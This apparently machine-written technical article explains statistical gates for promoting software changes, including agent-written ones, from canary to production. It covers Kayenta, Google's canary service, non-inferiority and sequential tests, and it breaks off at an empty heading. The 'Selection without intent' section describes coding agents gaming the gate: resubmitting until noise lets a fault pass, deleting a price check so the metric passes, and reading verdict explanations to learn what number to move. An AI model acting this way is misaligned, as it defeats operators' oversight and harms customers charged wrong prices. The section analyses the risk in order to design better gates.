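# Statistical gates for promoting agent-written changes from sandbox to production

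## What a promotion gate decides

A promotion gate is a rule that uses measurements to decide whether a software change may go to more of a service's users. Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that real customers, devices and networks will do to a new version, so engineers first release the change to a small part of the live service and compare that part with the rest. Based on this comparison, the gate promotes the change, holds it where it is or rejects it. Engineers call the small, time-limited release a canary. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces the name to John Scott Haldane's 1913 proposal to take caged canaries into mines to detect dangerous gases.

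Until recently, people wrote nearly all the changes that went through such gates. In 2026, AI coding agents draft a large share of them. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files, running programs and reading the results. It can turn a short request into a finished change.

### One change on its way to production

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up its checkout. The agent decides to keep prices in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that the checkout no longer fetches each price from the main database. The agent works first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The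 agent edits the code until it compiles and passes the tests, some of which the agent may have written. The only measurements at this point are test results, and the agent decides when it has finished.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. The tests run again, and a reviewer, either a colleague or another AI agent, approves the change or sends it back. Suppose the tests use a fixed list of prices. Real prices change during the day, so the cache sometimes serves an old one, and the payment step rejects the order when the cached price doesn't match the current price. The tests can't reveal this, and a quick reading of the code probably won't either.

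After the merge, a rollout tool (the program that installs new versions) puts the change on enough servers to carry, say, 1% of the traffic. These servers are the canary. A baseline, which is a copy of the current version, runs alongside them so that the two can be compared on real orders. With Google's Canary Analysis Service, a human has little to do at this stage. The rollout tool specifies which servers are the canary, which are the baseline (Google's word is "control") and what period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. Each of its checks covers one metric, such as the crash rate or the ratio of failed requests, and a single failed check fails the whole change. The service returns PASS, FAIL or, if it could not reach a verdict, NONE, and the rollout tool then rolls forward, rolls back or alerts a human. In 2018, according to Davidovič and Beyer, the service was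 evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

If the cache passes, the rollout tool widens the release in steps, which vary widely between companies. The hosting company Vercel goes through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each step, according to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026). Amazon starts on one machine, moves to one small region and takes most of a week to reach everywhere.

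*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes a rollout at Microsoft through four "rings" of users, with an experiment in each. A random part of the ring gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The team that owns the feature reads the results and decides whether to continue the rollout, though the system can shut down an extremely harmful release automatically.

| Ring | Users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
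|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and volunteers among the staff) | Under a hundred to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature; no serious bug worsens crashes and similar metrics by more than about 10% |
| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | Same limit of about 10%; no harm to product usage |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature's own metrics improve; no harm to crash rates or overall success metrics |
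| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Overall or feature metrics improve, sometimes with trade-offs |

### Two errors, and the one that the test limits

A canary tests a change on a sample of customers. Two identical versions will show different numbers of failed orders in the same hour because they serve different customers. So any gate will sometimes block a sound change (a false rejection) and sometimes promote a bad one (a false promotion).

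Statisticians handle this with a hypothesis test. The tester starts with a null hypothesis, a statement such as "the new version crashes no more often than the old one", and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The significance level, which the tester fixes in advance, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false by some stated amount, and depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is. Xia and colleagues report that Microsoft uses a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 in most cases.

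The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the significance level limits. The usual canary test takes "no regression" as its null, where a regression is a change for the worse in something the operator cares about. The gate blocks the change if the test finds significant harm and advances it otherwise. A 5% significance level therefore limits the chance of blocking a sound change to 5%. It does not limit the chance of passing a bad one, which is one minus the test's power.

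To limit false promotions directly, the operator has to reverse the null hypothesis. The operator first sets a tolerance, the largest worsening that counts as harmless, and the null hypothesis becomes "this change is worse by at least the tolerance". Rejecting it means promoting the change, so the significance level caps the probability of promoting a change that is at least that much worse. This is called a non-inferiority test, and drug trials use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one.

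Let *d* be how much worse the canary measured than the baseline, and let *s* be the standard error of *d*, the typical size of its random error. The usual gate blocks the change if *d* > 1.96*s*. A non-inferiority gate with tolerance Δ promotes the change only if *d* + 1.96*s* < Δ.

Microsoft's figures give a sense of scale. In the Dogfood ring for Office 365, Xia and colleagues calculate, a rollout has to run for at least seven days to detect a 10% change in a representative crash metric. At the usual settings that implies an *s* of about 3.6 percentage points, since 10 = (1.96 + 0.84)*s*. The usual gate then blocks a change that measures more than 7% worse, and a non-inferiority gate with a 10% tolerance promotes a change only if it measures less than 3% worse. If the canary measures 5% worse, the usual gate promotes it and the non-inferiority gate does not, on the same data. Over many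 changes, the normal approximation gives these rates:

| True effect on crashes | Usual gate promotes | Non-inferiority gate promotes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 80% |
| 5% more | 71% | 29% |
| 10% more | 20% | 2.5% |

(The top left figure is 97.5% because a two-sided test at 0.05 spends half of its errors on apparent improvements, which nobody blocks.)

The usual gate promotes one seriously bad build in five. The non-inferiority gate promotes only one in forty, but it also holds back one harmless build in five, compared with one in forty under the usual gate. Only more data reduces both error rates together. Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't help, because no finite sample can show that harm is exactly absent, and the gate would then promote a neutral change only 2.5% of the time.

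The gates also differ when data is thin. A short canary on a noisy metric makes *s* large, so almost every change passes under the usual null and almost none passes under the non-inferiority null. A weak test therefore helps an author who only wants the change promoted if the gate uses the usual null, but hurts that author if it uses the non-inferiority null.

A non-inferiority gate promotes a change only on strong evidence that any harm is smaller than a set tolerance. A check can include a tolerance without requiring that evidence. Davidovič and Beyer mention one whose null hypothesis is that a metric "didn't increase by more than 5 percent", so it blocks a change only on strong evidence that the harm exceeds 5%. Microsoft's Production ring is a mixed case because a team normally needs significant evidence of benefit before it ships a feature, but for crashes the absence of significant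 harm is enough.

There is a reasonable case for a lenient gate, because false rejections annoy engineers every day and lead them to work around it. Google accepted some loss of analytical quality to avoid inconveniencing users, yet some still ignored a canary failure and pushed a broken release. A gate that catches only disasters may be enough if most submitted changes are sound and a competent person has read each one, but both conditions are less likely to hold for agent-written changes.

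### Who writes the changes, and who reads them

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number.

Other counts are lower, partly because they measure different things. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests. This undercounts agent work, much of which leaves no mark. Robbes and colleagues measured adoption by project, and estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026 and 32% to 38% by the end of May.

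A gate acts on deployments rather than pull requests, which are only proposals. Vercel announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments to its infrastructure, up from under 3% six months earlier. The announcement doesn't separate production releases from previews, the temporary copies that developers use to look at a change. paddo points out that the total includes previews and that agents generate a lot of them. The figure is therefore good evidence that agents start many changes, but poor evidence of how many of those changes reach production.

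The number of reviewers has not grown nearly as fast. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, but 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Review by that last group adds little to what the sandbox has already measured.

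Many agent changes in public projects are merged without a second reader. Amplifying found that 56% of 268 merged agent pull requests, from repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and a developer who read the agent's work before merging it alone would not be counted as a reviewer. Some companies skip human review by policy. Arthur Viegers of Cursor, a coding-agent company, said at Vercel's London conference that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests, while a two-line change to authentication still goes to a human (Vercel, 2026).

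Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison repositories without agents, so agents do not explain all of the change. Whatever the cause, less careful review leaves more problems for the gate to catch.

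Some evidence also suggests that agent-written changes are faulty more often than human ones. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same open-source repositories and period. The odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent merges. A follow-up fix doesn't necessarily mean that any user was harmed, and the study did not look at canaries. Still, if a larger share of submitted changes is bad, a larger share of promoted changes will be bad too, even if the gate stays the same.

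### Selection without intent

In Barnett's data, the same agent supplied 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges. This is desirable, but it also means that an agent whose change is rejected will often make another submission soon, with the verdict available to it.

A coding agent can optimise against the gate without intending to cheat. Suppose the shop's faulty cache has a one-in-five chance of passing on each submission. When the gate rejects it, the agent, trying only to finish its task, changes something irrelevant and submits again, and the canary draws a new set of customers. If the draws are independent, the fault has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five submissions.

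Usually the agent will change something relevant, and then the gate's verdicts also influence which kinds of fault reach production. For example, if orders fail because cached prices are stale, one repair might refresh the prices, while another might remove the check that rejects orders with mismatched prices. A gate that measures only failed orders would pass both, even though the second repair makes customers pay the wrong price. The process keeps every change that passes, including those that cause harm nobody is measuring.

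Google met a version of this problem in 2018, with changes written by people. Its release-checking service learns from its past verdicts. When a check has failed often enough in similar releases, the service predicts the failure, treats it as normal behaviour for that system and leaves it out of the overall verdict, so that unusual but wanted changes can pass. Davidovič and Beyer warn that a user who keeps retrying a dangerous release will eventually train the service to accept it. They expected this risk to shrink as the tool became more reliable, because engineers would be more inclined to debug than to retry blindly. An agent, however, can retry with very little effort. Google also added plain-language explanations to failed verdicts to win over mistrustful engineers, and an agent could use these to find out which number it has to change.

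## Choosing metrics and comparing the canary with the running version

Before running any test, the operator has to make the canary and the baseline as alike as possible apart from the new code. Any other difference between them can shift the metrics in a way that looks like an effect of the new code, or hide harm that the new code causes.

### A fresh baseline at the same time

The simplest comparison, which needs no baseline, is to install the new version everywhere and compare the next hour's error rate with the previous hour's. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for reliability engineers, calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. A shop that released on a Monday would be comparing weekday customers with weekend ones. The method may expose a completely broken release sooner because it reaches every user, but they are all affected until the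 operator reverses it.

Running both versions at once solves that problem. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, advises against using the existing production servers as the comparison, even though doing so adds no cost. Servers that have run for weeks have full caches and settled memory use, while a new canary starts cold and may look slow only because it is new. A better comparison is a fresh baseline: the current version, started at the same time on the same number of servers, with the same amount and kind of traffic. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe a typical set-up with three instances (running copies of the program) on each side.

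A fresh baseline can't cancel out start-up effects caused by the change itself. The shop's new price cache is empty at first, so for the first few minutes it neither speeds up the checkout nor serves outdated prices. A canary that ended within those minutes would miss both effects.

Assigning users at random keeps differences between them from biasing the comparison. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary tests at Netflix that randomly give users the new or the existing version of an app. On average, this spreads slow connections and old devices evenly over both groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, which the standard error accounts for, so a significant difference is good evidence that the new version caused it. On servers, differences between machines matter too. With three instances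 per version, one machine on an overloaded network can shift the result however carefully the operator assigns users.

Whether the operator assigns customers or single requests also matters. Suppose 1% of the shop's requests go to the canary, 1% to the baseline and the rest to ordinary servers. A customer loads a page from the canary and gets an old price from the canary's cache. If the shop routes each request separately, there is a 98% chance an ordinary server handles the payment and rejects it. The failed order then counts against neither the canary nor the baseline. Google's chapter describes this kind of problem, in which the canary's response to one request changes the next, which then goes to the control. Keeping each customer on one version for the whole visit prevents this.

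Shared infrastructure causes a similar problem. If the canary overloads a database that both versions use, both slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google recommends absolute limits as well, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service. Davidovič and Beyer also describe comparing the back end that serves the canary with the one that serves the current version, which works only if the two are separate.

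### How Kayenta reaches a verdict

Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source program for canary analysis, in 2018. It is based on Netflix's internal system and runs as part of Spinnaker. Kayenta fetches each metric from a monitoring database as two time series, one for the canary and one for the baseline, and passes them to a component called the judge. A series might hold the average checkout time for each minute of an hour. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default judge.

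The judge first handles missing values, which it drops by default. If a metric then has no values left on either side, the judge labels it Nodata and leaves it out of the score. The operator can instead specify that a metric must have data, so that an empty series counts as a failure. A third setting replaces missing values with zeros, which suits error counts because many monitoring systems record nothing when no errors occur.

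These settings matter most when a change breaks the measurement. Suppose an agent rewrites the payment module and accidentally deletes the line that records payment errors. If the judge fills the gaps with zeros, the canary appears to have no errors and the metric passes. If the judge drops the gaps, it labels the metric Nodata and leaves it out of the score, and a group in which every metric is Nodata gets a full score of 100. The canary fails automatically only if at least half of all its metrics are Nodata. Requiring data would catch the deletion but would also fail a healthy service that had no errors to record.

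The judge then optionally removes outliers. It removes a value only if the value falls outside the 1st to 99th percentile and also lies outside the middle half of the values by more than three times the width of that half. This removes at most about 1% of the values at each end.

The judge then applies the Mann–Whitney U test to each metric. The test takes every pair of one canary value and one baseline value and counts how often the canary value is higher. If the two versions behave alike, that happens in about half of the pairs. The test uses only the order of the values, so they don't have to follow a bell curve. The judge also estimates the size of the shift as the median of the pairwise differences (the Hodges–Lehmann estimate), with a 98% confidence interval. A difference counts as real only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero that extends 25% of the estimate in each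 direction.

This rule is stricter than the 98% figure suggests. Let *D* be the estimated shift and *s* its standard error. The interval then runs from about *D* − 2.33*s* to *D* + 2.33*s*. The lower end must exceed 0.25*D*, so *D* must exceed 3.10*s*. If the data met all the test's assumptions, the judge would wrongly find an increase in an unchanged metric about once in a thousand tests. To catch a real regression with 80% probability, the judge needs about twice as much data as a test at Microsoft's usual settings. The band grows with the measured difference, so it does not define a tolerable amount of damage.

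The operator separately sets a tolerance as a ratio. With an allowed increase of 1.2, the judge ignores increases in the mean of up to 20%. It applies this limit only after the statistical test has found a difference, so a pass means only that the judge found no clear harm. In one of Spinnaker's examples, latency (the time a request takes) rises by 23% against an allowance of 20%, but the metric still passes because the data are noisy.

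| Label | When the judge assigns it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No clear difference in a direction that matters, or one within the allowed ratio | Counts as a pass |
| High or Low | The canary is clearly higher or lower, beyond the allowed ratio | Counts as a failure; can set the whole score to 0 if the operator marked the metric critical |
| Nodata | No values to compare | Left out of the score, but counts towards the 50% limit |
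| NodataFailMetric | No values for a metric that must have them | Counts as a failure |

Finally, the judge computes a score from 0 to 100. The operator sorts the metrics into groups and gives each group a weight. A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the total is the weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75. It also suggests running the canary for three hours and analyzing it every hour. Any analysis that scores below 75 ends the canary at once, and the last one must score at least 95 for the canary to pass. Operators can also send marginal scores to a human for approval.

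How metrics are grouped can decide whether the canary passes. Suppose the shop watches twenty metrics in a single group, and the judge labels the share of failed orders High and everything else Pass. The score is 19/20, or 95, which equals the threshold and therefore passes, so Kayenta promotes the faulty cache. If failed orders have their own group with a weight of 30, the same result scores 70 and the canary fails. Marking the metric critical also makes the canary fail.

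### Where the judge's assumptions fail

The Mann–Whitney calculation assumes that the values in a series are independent. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 values per metric, which an hour of one-minute readings supplies, but neighbouring readings tend to be similar because a machine that slows down usually stays slow for a while. If half of each minute's random deviation carries over into the next, the true standard error is about 1.7 times what the test assumes, and the judge wrongly reports an increase in about 4% of tests instead of 0.1%. Recording a value every ten seconds makes this worse, because it gives six times as many values but very little new information.

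Dependence can also hide harm. Suppose traffic builds up over an hour and the baseline's latency climbs steadily from 100 to 200 milliseconds, while the canary is 5 milliseconds slower in every minute. A minute-by-minute comparison would reveal the slowdown. The Mann–Whitney test does not pair values by minute, so it compares two wide, almost identical distributions and finds a difference of less than one standard error.

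Cleaning can remove real harm, but with Kayenta's default limits it can't remove much. It deletes at most one of 60 one-minute values at each end, so a one-minute outage could disappear from the data, but most of a ten-minute outage would remain. Ranking hides far more harm because it uses only the order of the values. Suppose the canary matches the baseline except for three minutes in which checkout takes ten seconds. The test result would barely change, and it would change no more if checkout took ten minutes. About 15 of the 60 minutes would have to be slow before the 98% interval excluded zero.

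The test's error rate also holds only if developers run the test once, at a time fixed in advance. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers ran Kayenta's tests several times during a canary to catch regressions early, and each extra run raises the chance of a false alarm.

Kayenta is still useful because large, lasting regressions remain detectable after all of these filters, and those are the ones an operator most needs to stop. But neither the 98% nor a score of 95 measures how reliable the verdict is.

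### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google's canary analysis service was widely used within the company by early 2018. It gives no score, since a single failed check fails the change. Davidovič and Beyer explain that the service withholds p-values and confidence scores so that rollout tools can't apply their own thresholds. Its checks include standard tests and in-house rules that imitate how a person would compare two graphs. Teams that don't want to choose checks can have the service run dozens of tests with different settings.

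The service rejects a change that fails any of dozens of tests, which would block nearly every change if the service did not also learn which failures are normal and ignore them. It groups its past verdicts on each metric and test by program, location, how recently the process restarted and other factors. Each kind of test has a minimum pass ratio, and the service ignores a failure if the share of past passes in similar situations is below that ratio. The service can therefore use a test that allows only a 1% deviation on a metric that often moves by more than 1%.

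The learning saves engineers from tuning each test, but the gate has no fixed error rate because its rule depends on what happened in earlier releases. When the service has no history and can't reconstruct any, it uses its most permissive behaviour, so a new metric on a new program gets the least protection. A rich history has a different drawback, because the service will flag a new version separately in every location if it takes twice as long per request, even if it does a much better job. Davidovič and Beyer also warn that purely relative comparisons work very badly for metrics that are normally zero.

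Kayenta is still under development. Spinnaker version 2026.3.0 lets it read metrics from the ClickHouse database and adds a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents operate other software. Other deployment tools can also call Kayenta. Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* page shows a baseline and a canary that start together and run for an hour, with a score of 90 needed to pass. By 2022, Netflix had added continuous tests to the release process of some client apps. Less is public about Google's service. Google's page for the rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* still links to the older canarying texts, so Google's current practice may differ from what they describe.

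### Which metrics to watch

Google's chapter advises ranking metrics by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". Errors and latency usually come first. Spinnaker adds saturation, meaning how close the service is to its capacity. For the shop, a reasonable selection would cover four kinds of metric:

| Kind | Example | Catches | Misses |
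|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing errors | Share of orders rejected at payment | Old prices from the cache | Orders that go through at the wrong price |
| Latency tail | Checkout time that only 1% of orders exceed | Long waits for a few customers | Orders that never finish, if the shop times only finished ones |
| Resource use | Processor time and memory per request | Leaks and waste before customers notice them | Harm that costs little computing |
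| Business counts | Completed orders per customer | Failures that produce no error message | Small losses, because buying varies so much |

A canary comparison needs more than one kind of metric. Netflix measures PlayDelay, the time between a viewer pressing play and the title starting. A title that never starts has no PlayDelay, so a version that failed for every viewer with a slow connection could improve the figure. Netflix therefore also counts successful play starts. Lindon and colleagues describe a canary in which this count exposed a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device.

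A metric also has to respond to the change and to little else. Total processor use on a machine rises when any other program on it gets busy, so processor time per request is better. "Page not found" errors may mean that the new version has lost a page, or only that someone has shared a broken link. Google suggests leaving such errors out and regularly requesting a known page to check that it is still there. If a 30-minute canary uses a metric that sums errors over the past hour, the total will include errors from before the canary started.

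The metric should also measure something close to the part that changed. Many companies set service-level objectives, which are targets for the whole service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. Davidovič and Beyer recommend metrics tied to these objectives, but note that one component can perform badly in a canary and hardly affect the metric for the whole service. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic and a 20% error rate raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point.

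A gate with too few metrics can miss faulty changes. To catch an agent that removes the price check, for example, the shop would have to compare the price each customer saw with the price it charged. But each added metric means more work, because someone has to decide what values are acceptable and revise those limits as the service changes. Limits that are too tight block sound releases until engineers ignore the gate. Davidovič and Beyer found that most of the data Google's systems produce helps only with debugging narrow problems, and that weakly relevant metrics give poor results.

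### Equal averages and a worse tail

A gate that compares only averages can miss harm, even when the metric is well chosen. Suppose every title takes 2 seconds to start on the current version, while on the new version 95% take 1.5 seconds and 5% take 11.5 seconds. Both versions average 2 seconds, but one viewer in twenty now waits nearly six times as long. Netflix's engineers treat very long waits as a severe regression even when they are rare. Lindon and colleagues argue that extra delay does more harm when it falls on people who already wait a long time, because they are closer to leaving.

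The Mann–Whitney test does even worse here than the average. Applied to individual plays, it would indicate an improvement because the new version is faster in 95% of pairs. Kayenta avoids this error if the operator gives it the right series, such as the delay that only 1% of plays exceed in each minute. That delay would be 11.5 seconds on the canary and 2 seconds on the baseline every minute.

Lindon and colleagues wanted a definition of "no worse" that covered the whole distribution, and they used stochastic ordering. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of plays that start within *x* seconds. The canary's delay is stochastically less than or equal to the baseline's if

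*F*<sub>canary</sub>(*x*) ≥ *F*<sub>baseline</sub>(*x*) for every *x*.

The canary is stochastically better if, at every waiting time, the share of its plays that have started is at least as large as the baseline's. In the example, this holds at 1.5 seconds, when 95% of canary plays and no baseline plays have started, but fails at 5 seconds, when 95% of canary plays and all baseline plays have started. So neither version is stochastically better.

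With this definition, engineers need not agree on how bad each second of delay is. If the ordering holds, the canary's expected loss is no higher than the running version's under any loss function that never falls as delay grows. Netflix's test takes the ordering as its null hypothesis and raises an alarm if the canary is clearly worse at any point. In one case, the canary increased the median PlayDelay by 11 to 255 milliseconds and the 75th percentile by 51 to 635 milliseconds (99% confidence).

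After an alarm, engineers still have to judge whether the change is bad overall, since a version can be worse at one point on the curve and better at the rest. The test also needs a lot of data to detect rare harm. By the paper's formula for a single look at 5% significance, detecting an observed gap of five percentage points between the two curves takes about 3,500 plays in each group, and detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 88,000.

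### Many metrics, one decision

Each metric that can block a change raises the chance of blocking a sound change. If each of *m* independent metrics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. With 20 metrics, that is 64%.

The chance of at least one false alarm is lower when the metrics are correlated. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) simulated eight metrics and found at least one false alarm in 34% of runs when they were independent and in 9% when they were almost perfectly correlated. In real experiments at Spotify, the typical correlation between metrics was close to zero. Server metrics such as errors and latency are probably more correlated than that, so the chance for a canary with eight metrics should fall between the two simulated figures.

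The standard way to limit false alarms across many metrics is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing twenty metrics at 0.25% each gives at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however the metrics are correlated. Holm's method, which is often more powerful, tests the smallest p-value at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. But it doesn't help a gate that blocks a change on any alarm, because both methods apply the same limit to the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits a search through thousands of genes better than a single decision to release.

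All of these corrections make a gate less likely to block sound changes, but if the gate promotes any change in which it detects no harm, they also make it promote more bad ones. The table below assumes 20 independent metrics and a bad change that harms one of them, by an amount that a single check at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. The non-inferiority gate uses that amount as its tolerance and promotes a change only if the data show, for every metric, that any harm is smaller.

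| Rule | Blocks a sound change | Promotes the bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Block on any alarm at 5% | 64% | 8% |
| Block on two or more alarms at 5% | 26% | 45% |
| Block on any alarm at 0.25% (Bonferroni) | 5% | 60% |
| The same with 2.5 times the data | 5% | 12% |
| Require non-inferiority on all 20 at 5% | 99% | Under 0.1% |
| The same with 2.5 times the data | 18% | 4% |

The second rule is equivalent to requiring a Kayenta score of 95 with all twenty metrics in one group, although Kayenta's individual tests are stricter than 5%. It still blocks a quarter of sound changes, and it lets nearly half of the bad ones through because the one alarm it allows can be the one caused by a real problem.

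The non-inferiority gate needs no correction to its significance level. To promote the bad change, it would have to make an error on the very metric that the change harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other 19 tests can only add reasons to block. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, build Spotify's decision rule on it. Spotify ships a change only if all of the following hold:

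- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. (A guardrail is a metric that must not worsen by more than a set tolerance.)
- No metric gets significantly worse, including the success metrics and guardrails.
- No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself.

Success metrics need the Bonferroni correction because one false improvement is enough to satisfy the first condition, but guardrails don't need it. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric should therefore be tested at 5%/2 = 2.5%, not 5%/12 = 0.4%. Schultzberg reports that 23% of comparisons in 1,296 recent Spotify experiments qualified to ship under this method, compared with 32% with no correction.

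Schultzberg's paper also gives a weaker argument for leaving guardrails uncorrected: if a success metric has truly improved, shipping is correct, so a false pass on a guardrail does no harm. This doesn't follow, because a change can increase music listening and still damage podcasts by more than the tolerance, which the guardrail is meant to prevent. The 5% limit on each guardrail's own test protects against this.

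The quality tests help with missing data. One checks whether the two groups have the planned sizes. If 10,000 users report from the baseline and only 9,600 from a canary planned to be the same size, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. More likely, some canary users can't report at all, perhaps because the app crashes before it sends anything. Those users are then missing from every other metric.

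Each guardrail needs more statistical power as the number of guardrails grows. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten clear it only 0.8<sup>10</sup> of the time, or less than 11%. To keep the overall chance of a false rejection at β, Schultzberg and colleagues divide β among the tests. A rollout with *G* guardrails and no success metric needs a power of 1 − β/*G* for each one, so with β at 20%, ten guardrails need 98% each and twenty need 99%. This works regardless of how the metrics are correlated. If the gate also blocks on significant harm or on quality faults, the required power rises a little further, because those tests also produce false alarms.

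With twenty guardrails, raising power from 80% to 99% takes about 2.5 times as much data. An operator who can't wait for that can accept tolerances about 1.6 times as wide or watch fewer metrics.

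## Testing continuously as data arrive

All the error rates so far assume that the gate tests the data once, at a time fixed in advance. A single test works badly for a canary. If the shop plans to test after three hours and the new cache breaks half of all orders, customers suffer for three hours before anyone acts. If it tests after five minutes, it will miss smaller faults. Halving the smallest regression that the test should catch quadruples the data it needs, which leaves a severe regression running even longer. Engineers therefore check the results repeatedly, starting early. Statisticians call this peeking, and it invalidates an ordinary test.

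### How peeking produces false alarms

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries comparing identical versions, with measurements for both drawn from the same distribution. They added one measurement per version at a time, ran a test at the 5% level after each new pair, and stopped at the first significant result or at 5,000 measurements per version. The Mann–Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, gave a false alarm in 57 of the 100 runs, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, did so in 64. Netflix's sequential test gave no false alarms.

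The measured difference between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance as data accumulate. At any one moment it has only a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96 standard errors, but a gate that tests repeatedly acts the first time it does. Successive tests share most of their data, so the false positive rate grows more slowly than it would over separate tests. By the usual normal approximation, three equally spaced tests raise a 5% rate to 11%, ten to 19% and a hundred to 37%. The rate keeps rising toward 100% with more tests, so an engineer who collects data until an ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis will eventually get a rejection, even if the null is true.

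Peeking causes false rejections in the usual gate but false promotions in a non-inferiority gate, where a significant result promotes the change. In the Microsoft example with a 10% tolerance, a build that crashes 10% more often has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test after seven days. If the team tests every day and promotes at the first pass, that chance rises to about 8%.

### Wald's test and confidence sequences

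A sequential test is designed to account for repeated looks at the data. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, trace the method to Jean Ville's work in 1939 and Abraham Wald's in 1945. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two precise hypotheses. After each observation, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The test stops once the ratio is high or low enough.

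Suppose the shop pairs each canary customer with a baseline customer and uses only the pairs in which exactly one of the two orders failed. The failed order is the canary's in half of these pairs if the versions are equally reliable, and in about three quarters if the canary fails three times as often and failures are rare. Each canary failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each baseline failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

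For a false-rejection rate α and a false-promotion rate β, Wald's approximate thresholds are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 20%, the gate blocks the change when the ratio reaches 16 and promotes it when the ratio falls to 0.21. Seven canary failures in a row would block it, and three baseline failures in a row would promote it. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this test to checking AI agents for regressions, where stopping early saves money because each trial can cost up to a dollar.

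Wald's test limits both error rates, but only when one of the two hypotheses it compares is true. A canary that fails 1.5 times as often as the baseline falls between those hypotheses, and the gate in this example would promote it more often than not. Operators rarely know in advance how much a bad change will raise the failure rate.

The mixture form of the test solves this by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible effects. If the shop gives equal weight to every possible share of canary failures from 0 to 1, then after *a* canary failures and *b* baseline failures, with *n* = *a* + *b*, the average ratio is

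2<sup>*n*</sup> × *a*! × *b*! / (*n* + 1)!

Suppose the canary accounts for 180 of 300 informative failures, the average result for a canary that fails 1.5 times as often as the current version. The likelihood ratio of "three times as often" to "equally often" is then less than 0.0001, so Wald's original test would have promoted the change long before this point. The mixture ratio is about 30, so a gate that blocks at 1/α, or 20 for a 5% level, would reject the hypothesis that the versions are equally reliable and block the change.

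The same calculation can estimate the size of the harm. The operator tests every possible share of canary failures in this way and keeps the ones that the data have not ruled out. After 300 failures, the remaining shares run from 50.3% to 69.2%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 54.5% to 65.5%, but its guarantee holds for one look only. The wider interval belongs to a confidence sequence, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as a series of sets *C*<sub>*t*</sub> that satisfies

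P(θ lies in *C*<sub>*t*</sub> for all *t* ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the true value. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth at one sample size. A confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every sample size, so the operator can watch it continuously and stop for any reason.

### Evidence as a fair bet

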